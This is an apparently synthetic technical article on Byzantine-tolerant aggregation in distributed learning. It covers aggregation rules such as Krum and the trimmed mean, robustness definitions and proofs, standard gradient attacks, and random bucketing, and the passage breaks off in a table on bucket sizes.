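# Probabilistic and deterministic robustness guarantees for Byzantine-tolerant aggregation in distributed learning

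## What problem does Byzantine-tolerant aggregation solve, and where does chance enter?

Byzantine-tolerant aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. Usually, a central server holds the model, and n machines, called workers, each hold part of the training data. The workers compute updates and the server combines them into one. If the server simply averages the updates, a single bad worker can steer the whole training run. Researchers have therefore proposed other ways to combine updates, called aggregation rules, that limit how far bad updates can move the result. Some methods have a proof that the limit holds in every run, whatever the workers send. For others, the proof covers only the average over the server's random choices, or it allows a small probability of failure.

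The term "Byzantine" comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982. In that problem, generals must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors.

### One round of training

Write θ for the model's parameters, a list of d numbers, and Lᵢ(θ) for the loss, meaning the model's average error on worker i's data. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Round t of distributed gradient descent then goes like this:

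1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ₋₁ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker i computes its gradient gᵢ = ∇Lᵢ(θₜ₋₁) and sends it back.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F to the n vectors it has received: Rₜ = F(g₁, …, gₙ).
4. The server updates the model: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − γRₜ, where γ is the step size.

In ordinary training, F is the plain average. Suppose five workers train a one-parameter model. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the right answer is about 1.0. The fifth sends −104. The server averages the five numbers, gets (4 − 104)/5 = −20, and takes a step twenty times too long in the wrong direction.

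The −104 comes from a general formula. A worker that knows the other vectors can make the average of all n vectors equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the same for every weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero, so fixing unequal weights in advance doesn't help. Giving the bad worker a weight of zero would help, but the server would have to know which worker is bad.

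A Byzantine worker may send arbitrary messages. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, list malicious attacks, hardware malfunctions and poisoned data as causes. Proofs usually assume the worst case. Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine workers collude, with access to the honest workers' vectors and the server's aggregation rule. A proof that holds under those assumptions also covers milder faults, such as a faulty memory chip. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine and the other n − f form the honest set S. The goal is to minimise the average loss over S alone, since the data on a Byzantine worker may be worthless, but the server isn't told which workers belong to S.

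### Why f must stay below n/2

No aggregation rule works once half the workers are Byzantine. For example, with four workers and f = 2, two workers might send 0 and two might send 1. The right answer is 0 if the first pair is honest and 1 if the second pair is, but the server receives the same four numbers in both cases and can't tell them apart. Choosing by coin toss doesn't help, because the server would be wrong half the time whichever pair is honest.

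*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction for general n. Its definition of robustness requires a rule to return exactly the honest workers' value whenever they all agree. If f ≥ n/2, two groups of n − f workers can each agree on a different value, and the rule would have to return both.

### Four aggregation rules

One natural replacement for the average is the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding workers can defeat this rule. Suppose five honest workers all send 1, one Byzantine worker sends 1,000, and a second sends 167.5, which is the average of all seven values. The average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the values, so the server picks 167.5. To fix this, they proposed a rule called Krum, which ignores the vectors farthest from each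 candidate when scoring it.

Krum and three other rules recur throughout the literature. With x₁, …, xₙ for the received vectors and ‖·‖ for ordinary (Euclidean) length:

- Krum returns the received vector whose near neighbours lie closest to it: Krum = xⱼ for the j that minimises Σ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖², where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 other vectors nearest to xⱼ.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors: GM = the y that minimises Σᵢ ‖y − xᵢ‖.
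- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately: [CWMed]ₖ = median([x₁]ₖ, …, [xₙ]ₖ).
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest: [CWTM]ₖ = (1/(n − 2f)) × the sum of the n − 2f middle values of [x₁]ₖ, …, [xₙ]ₖ.

Blanchard and colleagues' version of Krum requires 2f + 2 < n. Allouah and colleagues analyse a variant that keeps the n − f vectors nearest the candidate, including the candidate itself, and works for every f < n/2. The geometric median has no closed formula, so programs approximate it by iteration. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean as replacements for the average in distributed gradient descent.

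All four rules return a value close to 1 despite the worker that sent −104. With f = 1, Krum and both medians return 1.0. The trimmed mean discards −104 and 1.1, then averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 to get about 0.97.

### When honest workers disagree

That example was easy because the honest workers nearly agreed. Much of the early theory assumed that every honest worker draws its data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, honest gradients cluster and a false one stands out. In practice, workers often hold quite different data. If one has mostly pictures of the digit 3 and another has mostly pictures of the digit 8, their gradients will differ even if both workers compute them accurately.

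The standard measure of this heterogeneity is a number G² that bounds the mean squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their average. Writing L_S for the average loss over S, the condition is

(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_S(θ)‖² ≤ G² for every θ,

with the sum running over the honest workers i in S. When G = 0, all honest workers have the same gradient at every θ.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a small example of how robust aggregation rules can fail with no attacker present. Of eleven honest workers, six hold the value −1 and five hold +1. The mean is −1/11, but the median is −1, and so is the geometric median, since the two medians coincide for single numbers. Krum can only return one of the vectors it received, and it picks −1 because a −1 has more close neighbours than a +1. These three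 rules therefore return an answer that ignores nearly half the workers. The trimmed mean does better with f = 2, returning −1/7, but as f grows it discards more values and moves towards the median. In a training run on unbalanced image data, Karimireddy and colleagues found that Krum and both medians failed in the same way, learning only the two or three most common classes.

Suppose ten honest workers split evenly between −1 and +1, so their mean is 0, and one Byzantine worker sends +1. The median of the eleven values is then +1. The Byzantine worker has decided the outcome, and no filter could have caught it because five honest workers sent the same number.

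Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a worker whose update looks odd. The update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from an honest worker with rare data, in which case it is some of the most valuable information in the round. Because the server cannot tell which, heterogeneity sets a floor on the error of every method.

### The attacks used in experiments

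Most attacks in the experimental literature exploit the spread among honest vectors in one way or another. Write ḡ for the average of the honest vectors in a round. Five attacks are standard:

- Sign flipping: the Byzantine workers send −ḡ, the honest average reversed.
- Label flipping: each Byzantine worker computes its gradient correctly but on false labels, for instance with every digit l relabelled as 9 − l.
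- Mimic: all Byzantine workers copy the vector of one honest worker, which gives that worker's data too much weight.
- ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"): the Byzantine workers send ḡ shifted in every coordinate by a modest multiple of the honest workers' standard deviation.
- Inner-product manipulation, or "Fall of Empires": the Byzantine workers send −εḡ for some ε > 0, in order to turn the server's update against the true gradient.

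*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the ALIE attack. The attackers' shift can be small enough to pass as ordinary variation in any one round, but it adds up when they repeat it over many rounds.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) introduced inner-product manipulation in *Fall of Empires* and used it to break Krum and the coordinate-wise median. They argued that keeping the aggregate within a fixed distance of the true gradient is not enough. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the rule guarantees an error of at most 0.2, the aggregate can be −0.1, and the server then steps uphill. Gradients shrink as training approaches a good model, so the danger grows towards the end.

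Sign flipping, ALIE and inner-product manipulation all have the form ḡ + ηa, where a is a direction and η a strength. With a = −ḡ, setting η = 2 gives sign flipping. The experiments in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) use η = 1.1, which gives −0.1ḡ, or ε = 0.1 in the original notation. Attacks with the same name can differ quite a lot in severity between papers. Karimireddy and colleagues fix ε at 0.1, whereas Allouah and colleagues search in every round for the η that pushes the aggregate furthest from ḡ, for both ALIE and inner-product manipulation.

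### Where chance enters

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) are both pre-aggregation methods for handling heterogeneity. Before the aggregation rule runs, the server averages the received vectors in groups to make the honest ones more alike. Bucketing splits the vectors at random into groups of s and averages each group, while NNM replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself.

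Unlike NNM, bucketing thus depends on a random draw. Training can also involve chance in other ways, most of them unrelated to Byzantine workers.

The most common source of randomness is the minibatch. Computing a gradient over all of a worker's data is slow, so workers usually compute it on a small random sample instead. The result is correct on average but noisy, and σ² denotes a bound on its mean squared distance from the worker's true gradient. Averaging over 25 examples instead of one divides the typical error by five. Many algorithms also use worker momentum, in which each honest worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ, with β between 0 and 1. This reduces the minibatch noise but not the differences between workers' data.

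Noise and heterogeneity look alike at the server because both spread the honest vectors apart, but they call for different remedies. A larger minibatch reduces noise, but as Karimireddy and colleagues point out, it does not make a worker that has only the digit 3 in its data resemble one that has only the digit 8.

Chance also enters if the server contacts only some of the workers in each round, as it may when there are very many. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, which would be a safe fraction if the server contacted every worker. If it instead picks 5 at random, at least 3 of the 5 will be Byzantine about once in 150 rounds, and in such a round no aggregation rule can guarantee robustness.

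Finally, the server may choose at random which model to output. Proofs for noisy gradient descent often bound the average squared gradient over all T rounds, and picking a round uniformly at random is a simple way to turn that into a statement about one model. Allouah and colleagues do this in the minibatch version of their algorithm. In the full-gradient version, the server outputs the model whose aggregate Rₜ had the smallest norm, so this choice involves no chance.

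Allouah and colleagues call minibatch sampling and the choice of output model "natural sources of randomness", as distinct from the shuffling in bucketing, which the defence itself adds. They consider a guarantee that averages over natural randomness alone strictly stronger than one that also averages over the shuffle. "Natural" is perhaps slightly loaded, since an unlucky minibatch can spoil a round just as an unlucky shuffle can. The two kinds differ in whether the randomness can be removed. Workers can reduce minibatch noise by drawing larger samples, and eliminate it by computing full gradients. If they compute full gradients and the server picks the output model by its norm, gradient descent with NNM and any of the four rules above has no random step left, so the same messages always produce the same model. Under bucketing, two runs that start from identical messages can still give different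 results in the first round, because the server may draw a different permutation in each.

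## What does it mean to guarantee robustness, with certainty or with probability?

A robustness guarantee for a single round bounds the distance between the server's aggregate and the average of the honest vectors. A guarantee for a whole training run bounds the size of the gradient of the honest workers' loss at the final model, because gradient descent stops changing the model when the gradient is zero. Either bound can be probabilistic. Even when the bound for each round holds with certainty, the bound on the final model may hold only on average.

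### One aggregation step

Most recent proofs start from a property that Allouah and colleagues call (f, κ)-robustness. For a set S of workers, write x̄_S for the average of their vectors and V_S for the variance, which is the mean squared distance from that average:

V_S = (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², with the sum running over i in S.

An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f workers,

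‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ V_S.

κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller values are better. The inequality contains no probability. The error it allows grows with the disagreement among the honest workers, and is tiny when they nearly agree.

The bound has to hold for every set of n − f workers because the server can't identify the honest set. In the earlier example, five workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −104. If −104 is the false value, the median of 1.0 equals the honest average. But −104 might come from an honest worker with very unusual data, and 1.1 from the Byzantine worker. The honest average is then about −25.3, and the median misses it by 26.3. The definition allows this error because the variance of that honest set is also very large, about 2,066. The squared error of 690 is roughly a third of the variance, so for five workers and f = 1, the median's κ can't be below a third.

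In practice nobody knows f exactly, so the server works with an upper bound f̂. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule with coefficient κ against f̂ Byzantine workers has the same κ against any smaller number f. The proof uses all subsets of n − f̂ workers inside the honest set S. The rule's output is close to the average of each subset, the mean of these averages is x̄_S, and the subsets' variances are on average no larger than V_S. Overestimating f is therefore safe, but the server keeps the worse coefficient for f̂.

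*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the property, which replaces V_S with the largest variance along any single direction. V_S adds up the variance over all d directions, so it can be up to d times larger. A rule that meets the stricter condition also meets the original one with the same κ.

(f, κ)-robustness doesn't cover every aggregation method. Ruan and colleagues, who assume only this property of the aggregation rule, exclude methods that give each worker a trust score. Such methods typically need a clean dataset on the server.

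### Older definitions, with expectations in them

The first definition of this kind, from Blanchard and colleagues in 2017, was probabilistic. They treated the honest vectors as independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient g, and let the Byzantine vectors depend on those draws in any way. A rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, if

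⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

and if the second, third and fourth moments of ‖F‖ stay within a fixed combination of the moments of an honest gradient. The inequality makes the aggregate point, on average, to the same side as the true gradient, so that a small step lowers the loss. The condition on moments rules out aggregates that are usually fine but occasionally enormous. The expectation here runs over the workers' minibatches. F itself is a deterministic function.

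Krum has this property only while the gradient is large compared with the noise. Blanchard and colleagues' condition is η(n, f) σ < ‖g‖, where σ is the typical length of the noise, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and η grows with n and f. For n = 17 and f = 4, η is about 9.7, so the gradient must be nearly ten times as long as the typical noise. The condition will eventually fail in any successful training run with persistent noise, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves.

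Karimireddy and colleagues dropped the assumption that all honest workers share one distribution. Their (δmax, c)-agnostic robust aggregator is a rule with the following property. Suppose that f/n ≤ δmax < 1/2, and that E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ² for each fixed pair of honest workers i and j. Then the output x̂ satisfies

E‖x̂ − x̄_S‖² ≤ c (f/n) ρ².

"Agnostic" means that the rule may use f but not ρ², which changes during training. The expectation in the premise averages over the noise in the honest vectors, and the one in the conclusion also averages over any random draws the rule makes, which is how bucketing can qualify.

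The word "fixed" in the premise is a problem for Krum, because Krum picks a vector after seeing all of them. Karimireddy and colleagues show that among m vectors, each at an expected squared distance of at most ρ² from the mean, the farthest can have an expected squared distance of order mρ². A rule that selects a single vector might select that one. They get around this for Krum only if fewer than a quarter of its inputs are Byzantine. (f, κ)-robustness avoids the problem because V_S measures the spread of the vectors that actually arrived, and Allouah and colleagues' variant of Krum does not need the one-quarter limit.

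### Getting from one definition to the other

An (f, κ)-robust rule is always an agnostic robust aggregator. Allouah and colleagues prove this by rewriting the variance in terms of pairs:

V_S = (1/(2(n − f)²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², with i and j both running over S.

The (f, κ) bound holds for every outcome of the noise, so it also holds on average over the noise. Each pair contributes at most ρ² in expectation, which gives

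E‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ E[V_S] ≤ (κ/2) ρ².

Setting κ/2 equal to c f/n gives c = κn/(2f). If κ is of order f/n, c stays bounded. If κ instead stays at a constant such as 4 as f/n shrinks, then c is 200 with 100 workers, one of them Byzantine. The definition is still formally satisfied, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

The converse fails. A randomised rule can meet the expected bound if it makes no error in 99 draws out of 100 and, in the remaining one, a squared error 100 times the permitted average. The same construction works with any larger number in place of 100, so no κ that holds for every draw can follow from c.

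Converting the guarantee back weakens it even without randomness, because ρ² bounds the largest squared distance between two honest vectors, while V_S is an average. Suppose all honest workers send 0 except one, which sends D. Then ρ² is D², but V_S is about D²/(n − f). A rule whose squared error is a fixed fraction of D² can therefore have a κ that grows in proportion to n.

### Guarantees on the trained model

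For the model as a whole, Allouah and colleagues define (f, ε)-resilience. An algorithm has this property if, despite f Byzantine workers, it outputs a model θ̂ with ‖∇L_S(θ̂)‖² ≤ ε, where S is now the actual honest set. They bound the gradient instead of the loss because finding the lowest loss of a neural network is computationally intractable in general. The literature contains four forms of such a guarantee:

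| Form | Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | ‖∇L_S(θ̂)‖² ≤ ε in every run | Nothing above ε |
| In expectation | E‖∇L_S(θ̂)‖² ≤ ε | Single runs may exceed ε |
| High probability | ‖∇L_S(θ̂)‖² ≤ ε with probability at least p | Any error at all in the failing runs |
| Almost sure convergence | ‖∇L_S(θₜ)‖ → 0 with probability 1 | Any error at any finite round |

The guarantee is deterministic only if nothing in the run is random. If the workers compute full gradients, the variance among honest workers' gradients is at most G² in every round, so the output of an (f, κ)-robust rule stays within a squared distance of κG² from the true gradient. Allouah and colleagues use this to bound the final squared gradient norm by 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

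With minibatches, the rule still satisfies the same inequality in every round, but the variance on the right-hand side is random. Its mean is at most G² + σ², so the expected squared error of one step is at most κ(G² + σ²), and the final bound on the model holds in expectation. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that their minibatch result may therefore not establish (f, ε)-resilience as they defined it.

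Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, repeat the deterministic definition but prove a theorem about an expectation. Their server picks a random subset of coordinates in each round, to save communication, and also picks the output model at random. Boudou and colleagues put the expectation into the definition and measure the loss instead of the gradient. So a reader can't tell from the word "resilient" which of the four forms a paper's theorem takes.

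High-probability guarantees often contain an expectation. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, study training without a server, in which each worker combines its model with those of a few randomly chosen peers. With probability at least p, no honest worker ever draws more than a set number of Byzantine peers, and their bound on the expected squared gradient then holds. That expectation still covers the gradient noise, so a run can end above ε even when no honest worker exceeds that number. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), the bound on the model holds except with a failure probability that the user sets in advance to any value above zero. The aggregation step is an ordinary (f, κ)-robust rule with a sufficiently small κ.

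Almost sure convergence is the oldest of the four in this literature. Blanchard and colleagues proved that under Krum, with suitably shrinking step sizes, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1. One assumption limits this result: η(n, f) times the noise must stay below the length of the gradient everywhere, so the noise would have to vanish as the gradient does. They therefore interpret the result as reaching a region where the loss is "almost flat", with a gradient no longer than about ησ. The result also comes without a rate, so it gives no bound on the model after a given number of rounds.

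"Almost surely" and "always" differ only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In a round, Bucketing chooses one of n! permutations, each with positive probability. So if a statement about one round holds almost surely for given messages, it holds for every permutation.

### What an average implies about a single run

A deterministic bound implies both the bound in expectation and the high-probability bound, with the same ε. A high-probability bound alone does not limit the expected error, because the error can be arbitrarily large in the rare cases where the bound fails.

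An expectation does say something about probabilities, through Markov's inequality. If a squared error Z has mean at most ε, then for any q between 0 and 1

P(Z ≥ ε/q) ≤ q.

This holds because Z is never negative, so if it reached ε/q with a probability above q, those cases alone would push the mean above ε. An expected error of 0.01 guarantees an error below 0.2 with probability at least 95%, and below 10 with probability at least 99.9%. This bound can't be improved without further information. The randomised rule that concentrates all its error in one draw out of 100 meets it exactly at q = 1%.

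When a bound on expected error is used to limit the error in every round with high probability, the limit grows with the number of rounds. Suppose each of 800 rounds has an expected squared error of at most ε. By Markov's inequality, the squared error in any one round exceeds 100ε with probability at most 1%. But if each round did exceed that limit with probability 1%, independently of the others, only about one run in 3,100 would stay within it for all 800 rounds. To be 95% sure about every round at once, one can divide the 5% equally among the rounds, which raises the limit per round to 800ε/0.05 = 16,000ε, or a distance of about 126√ε.

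Most convergence proofs need only the average error over the run to be small, not the error in every round. That average also has mean at most ε, so applying Markov's inequality once shows that it is below 20ε with probability at least 95%, however long the run. But an average of 20ε over 800 rounds allows an error of 16,000ε in one round and no error in the other 799. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether training can recover from one step that bad.

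Markov's inequality gives a loose bound because it uses only the mean. Knowing more about the distribution can make the bound much tighter. El Mrini and colleagues need a number of peers that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, because the count of Byzantine peers in a random sample is rarely far from its average.

### A lower bound on κ, with or without randomness

No rule can have an arbitrarily small κ. Allouah and colleagues prove this with a single input, in which n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1.

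1. Suppose the workers that sent 0 are the honest ones. Their average is 0 and their variance is 0, so the rule must return exactly 0.
2. Suppose instead that the honest set consists of the f workers that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. Its average is f/(n − f), and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².
3. The server received the same numbers in both cases, so it still returns 0. Its squared error is now f²/(n − f)².
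4. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

With 17 workers the bound is 1/15 for f = 1, 4/9 for f = 4 and 8 for f = 8.

Randomising a single aggregation step can't push κ below f/(n − 2f), even under the more lenient requirement that only the expected error meet the bound. Suppose that E‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ V_S for every input and every set S, where the expectation is over the rule's own random draw. Step 1 then shows that the expected squared output is at most zero. Since a squared number is never negative, the rule must return 0 with probability 1, and the remaining steps are unchanged.

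This proof depends on honest workers agreeing perfectly, but Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound for the trained model doesn't use exact recovery. They consider a one-parameter problem in which f workers report the gradient μθ − G√(n/f), for a constant μ > 0, and the others report μθ. If all n workers are honest, the true gradient is μθ − G√(f/n). If the f workers are lying, it is μθ. The server cannot distinguish these cases, and the two possible gradients differ by G√(f/n) at every θ. Whatever model the server outputs, at least one of the two gradients there has a squared value of at least fG²/(4n).

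Randomizing the output doesn't let the server avoid this error either. For every θ, the average of the two squared gradients is at least fG²/(4n). This also holds in expectation when θ is random, so one of the two expected squared gradients is at least this large. The best compromise is the model halfway between the two solutions. Choosing one of the two solutions by a fair coin toss gives an expected squared gradient of fG²/(2n), which is twice as large.

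### How close the four basic rules come

Allouah and colleagues prove a value of κ for each of the four basic rules. With r = f/(n − 2f), and with 17 workers in the numerical columns:

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.6 | 8.3 | 324 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.6 | 8.3 | 324 |
| Krum (their variant) | 6(1 + r) | 6.4 | 8.7 | 54 |
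| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.43 | 3.9 | 432 |
| Lower bound for any rule | r | 0.07 | 0.44 | 8 |

The proof for the geometric median is short. Let y be the geometric median and x̄ the average of the set S. By the triangle inequality, ‖y − xᵢ‖ is at least ‖y − x̄‖ − ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ for each of the n − f workers in S, and at least ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ − ‖y − x̄‖ for each of the f workers outside it. Adding all n inequalities gives

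Σ_all ‖y − xᵢ‖ ≥ (n − 2f) ‖y − x̄‖ + Σ_outside ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ − Σ_S ‖xᵢ − x̄‖.

Since y minimises the total distance to the received vectors, the left-hand side is at most the total distance from x̄, which is Σ_outside ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ + Σ_S ‖xᵢ − x̄‖. The terms for the workers outside S cancel, so it doesn't matter what those workers sent, and what remains is

(n − 2f) ‖y − x̄‖ ≤ 2 Σ_S ‖xᵢ − x̄‖.

The square of a sum of n − f numbers is at most n − f times the sum of their squares, so squaring both sides gives ‖y − x̄‖² ≤ 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² V_S, where (n − f)/(n − 2f) = 1 + r. For single numbers the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the bound also holds for the coordinate-wise median in each coordinate. Summing over the coordinates leaves κ unchanged. Karimireddy and colleagues' earlier bound for bucketing with the coordinate-wise median contained a factor d, which makes it useless for a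 modern network.

The entries are upper bounds with inexact constants. With 17 workers and f = 8, the trimmed mean discards 16 values in each coordinate and keeps the middle one, which makes it the median. The median's bound of 324 therefore also applies to the trimmed mean, so the 432 in the table is larger than necessary.

The behaviour when f is small matters more. As f/n falls towards zero, the lower bound and the trimmed mean's κ fall with it, while the other three stay at 4 or 6. Better proofs wouldn't bring these three towards zero, because when the honest workers are split evenly between −1 and +1, a single Byzantine worker can create a majority by sending +1, however many honest workers there are. The honest average is 0 and the variance is 1, but both medians and Krum return +1, so their squared error equals the variance. Allouah and colleagues use this kind of input to show that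 κ for these three rules is at least 1/3 for every n > 2f with f ≥ 1.

On the same input, the trimmed mean drops one value from each end, averages the other 999 and returns 1/999. It gets this close because it averages almost all the values it receives. The set of values it keeps differs from the set of honest values by at most 3f elements, and any false value that remains after trimming lies between honest ones, so the error shrinks as f/n does. When f = 0, the trimmed mean is the plain average.

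Thus, only the trimmed mean, of the four, achieves a κ of order f/n on its own, provided that f stays below a fixed fraction of n smaller than one half. The other three need some averaging first. NNM brings their κ down to order f/n for every input, whereas bucketing reduces the spread of the honest vectors only in expectation over its random draw.

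## How does random bucketing work, and what does it guarantee?

Bucketing averages small random groups of the received vectors, then passes the group averages to an ordinary aggregation rule F. For a bucket size s, the server does the following in every round:

1. Draw a permutation π of the numbers 1 to n, with all n! permutations equally likely.
2. Cut the shuffled list x_π(1), …, x_π(n) into consecutive buckets of s vectors. This gives m = ⌈n/s⌉ buckets (n/s rounded up), and the last one is smaller if s does not divide n.
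3. Average the vectors in each bucket to get y₁, …, y_m.
4. Update the model with F(y₁, …, y_m).

Suppose five workers again send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −104, and the server uses buckets of two. If the permutation is 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the buckets are {1.0, −104}, {0.9, 1.1} and {1.0}. Their averages are −51.5, 1.0 and 1.0, and the median of those is 1.0. Bucketing has brought the honest values closer together, since 0.9 and 1.1 average to 1.0. But the false value now corrupts one in three of the median's inputs instead of one in five.

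### Median-of-means and resampling

Allouah and colleagues note that bucketing resembles the median-of-means estimator, an older statistical method for which they cite a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin. The estimator estimates the mean of a distribution that occasionally produces extreme values. It splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so an extreme value can distort only its own group's average.

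In that setting all observations come from one distribution, so any division into groups is as good as any other. But when workers have different data, always grouping the same two would make their bucket represent those two datasets in every round. Shuffling gives all full buckets of honest vectors the same distribution, centred on the honest average.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Resampling* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020), the first version of the bucketing paper, used a slightly different procedure. The server copied each vector s times, shuffled the sn copies and averaged them in n groups of s. A Byzantine worker could then spoil up to s of the n averages, the same share as when it spoils one of n/s buckets. The same researchers later found that the two procedures converged at almost the same rate, and preferred bucketing because it gives the aggregation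 rule fewer vectors to process. This reduces computation considerably for Krum, which compares every pair of inputs.

The final version also distinguishes bucketing from BASGD, a method for workers that report at different times. BASGD also averages gradients in groups, but it reassigns workers to groups only when a timer runs out. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that, as a result, its group averages don't necessarily have the same distribution.

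### How much averaging reduces the spread

Call a bucket clean if it contains no Byzantine vector, and write N = n − f for the number of honest workers. Fix the vectors and let only the permutation vary. If a bucket of s vectors is clean, every set of s honest workers is equally likely to be in it. Its expected squared distance from the honest average x̄_S follows from a short calculation, with zᵢ = xᵢ − x̄_S:

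1. The bucket average y differs from x̄_S by 1/s times the sum of zᵢ over the bucket. The squared length of that sum is Σ‖zᵢ‖² plus the inner products ⟨zᵢ, zⱼ⟩ for all i ≠ j in the bucket.
2. A given honest worker is in the bucket with probability s/N, and a given pair with probability s(s − 1)/(N(N − 1)).
3. Over all honest workers, Σ‖zᵢ‖² = N V_S. Because the zᵢ add up to zero, their inner products over all i ≠ j add up to −N V_S.
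4. Combining these gives E‖y − x̄_S‖² = (1/s²) [s V_S − s(s − 1)V_S/(N − 1)], or

E‖y − x̄_S‖² = (V_S/s) × (N − s)/(N − 1).

The factor 1/s is the usual effect of averaging s independent draws. The other factor is a little below 1 when s is small, because a bucket never contains the same worker twice. With 13 honest workers and s = 2, the product is 0.458 V_S. Resampling gives 0.48 V_S, because its groups can contain two copies of the same vector.

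Karimireddy and colleagues state the reduction as their Lemma 1, in terms of distances between buckets. They assume that the received vectors are independent and that E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ² for each fixed pair of honest workers. The lemma's conclusion is that at least m(1 − sf/n) buckets are clean, that each clean bucket has the right mean, and that any fixed pair of them satisfies

E‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² ≤ ρ²/s.

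The counting argument above confirms this without assuming that the honest vectors are independent of one another. The expected squared distance between two full clean buckets is exactly 1/s times the average squared distance between two different honest vectors. The random permutation alone produces the reduction, provided the server draws it independently of the honest vectors.

The proof requires every bucket to be full. With 17 workers and s = 2, one bucket always holds a single vector, and if that vector is honest, its expected squared distance from x̄_S is still V_S. Allouah and colleagues assume for simplicity that s divides n, and mention that incomplete buckets weaken the guarantee slightly.

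In some draws, though, the bucket averages are as spread out as the original vectors.

### The price: more contamination

A single Byzantine vector can move its bucket's average anywhere. If the f Byzantine vectors fall into f different buckets, f of the ⌈n/s⌉ averages are contaminated, so the Byzantine fraction rises from f/n to about sf/n. Up to (s − 1)f honest vectors share those buckets and no longer help.

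No rule works unless the contaminated buckets are a minority. That requires f < ⌈n/s⌉/2, which leads to the limit

s ≤ ⌊n/(2f)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If n/(2f) is a whole number, the limit itself is too large, because exactly half the buckets could then be contaminated. For 17 workers this can't happen:

- With f = 4, n/(2f) is 2.1, so s can be at most 2. The server gets nine buckets, of which at most four are contaminated. With s = 3 there would be only six buckets, and four bad ones would be a majority.
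- With f = 2, n/(2f) is 4.25, so s can be at most 4. The server gets five buckets, of which at most two are contaminated.

If more than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, the limit is s = 1, which only shuffles the vectors.

The limit assumes an unlucky permutation, but these are common. With f = 4 and s = 2, all four Byzantine vectors fall into different buckets in 66% of permutations. With s = 3, at least half of the six buckets are contaminated in 93% of permutations. The server therefore needs a reliable upper bound on f, because underestimating f leads it to make the buckets too large.

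If the server respects the limit on bucket size, there are more buckets than Byzantine workers, so at least one bucket contains no malicious vector. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) warn in *FedSECA* that every bucket may contain one when only a few organisations train a model together. Their concern applies to the setting they study, where Byzantine workers are close to a majority, but there the limit rules out bucketing altogether.

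### Choosing s within the limit

Larger buckets reduce the spread but leave the rule with a larger share of bad inputs. The earlier proof for the geometric median makes it possible to compare the two effects, because it works for distances from any reference point, including x̄_S. With g clean buckets and b contaminated ones, it gives

‖GM(y₁, …, y_m) − x̄_S‖² ≤ 4 (g/(g − b))² × the clean buckets' mean squared distance from x̄_S.

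The next table shows this for 17 workers, assuming that every Byzantine vector contaminates a separate bucket and that the incomplete bucket is clean. With s = 1, there is no bucketing.

| f | s | Buckets | Contaminated, at most | Expected squared distance of a full clean bucket | Bound on expected squared error, geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 2 | V_S | 5.3 V_S |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.46 V_S | 4.2 V_S |
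| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 V_S | 5.3 V_S |
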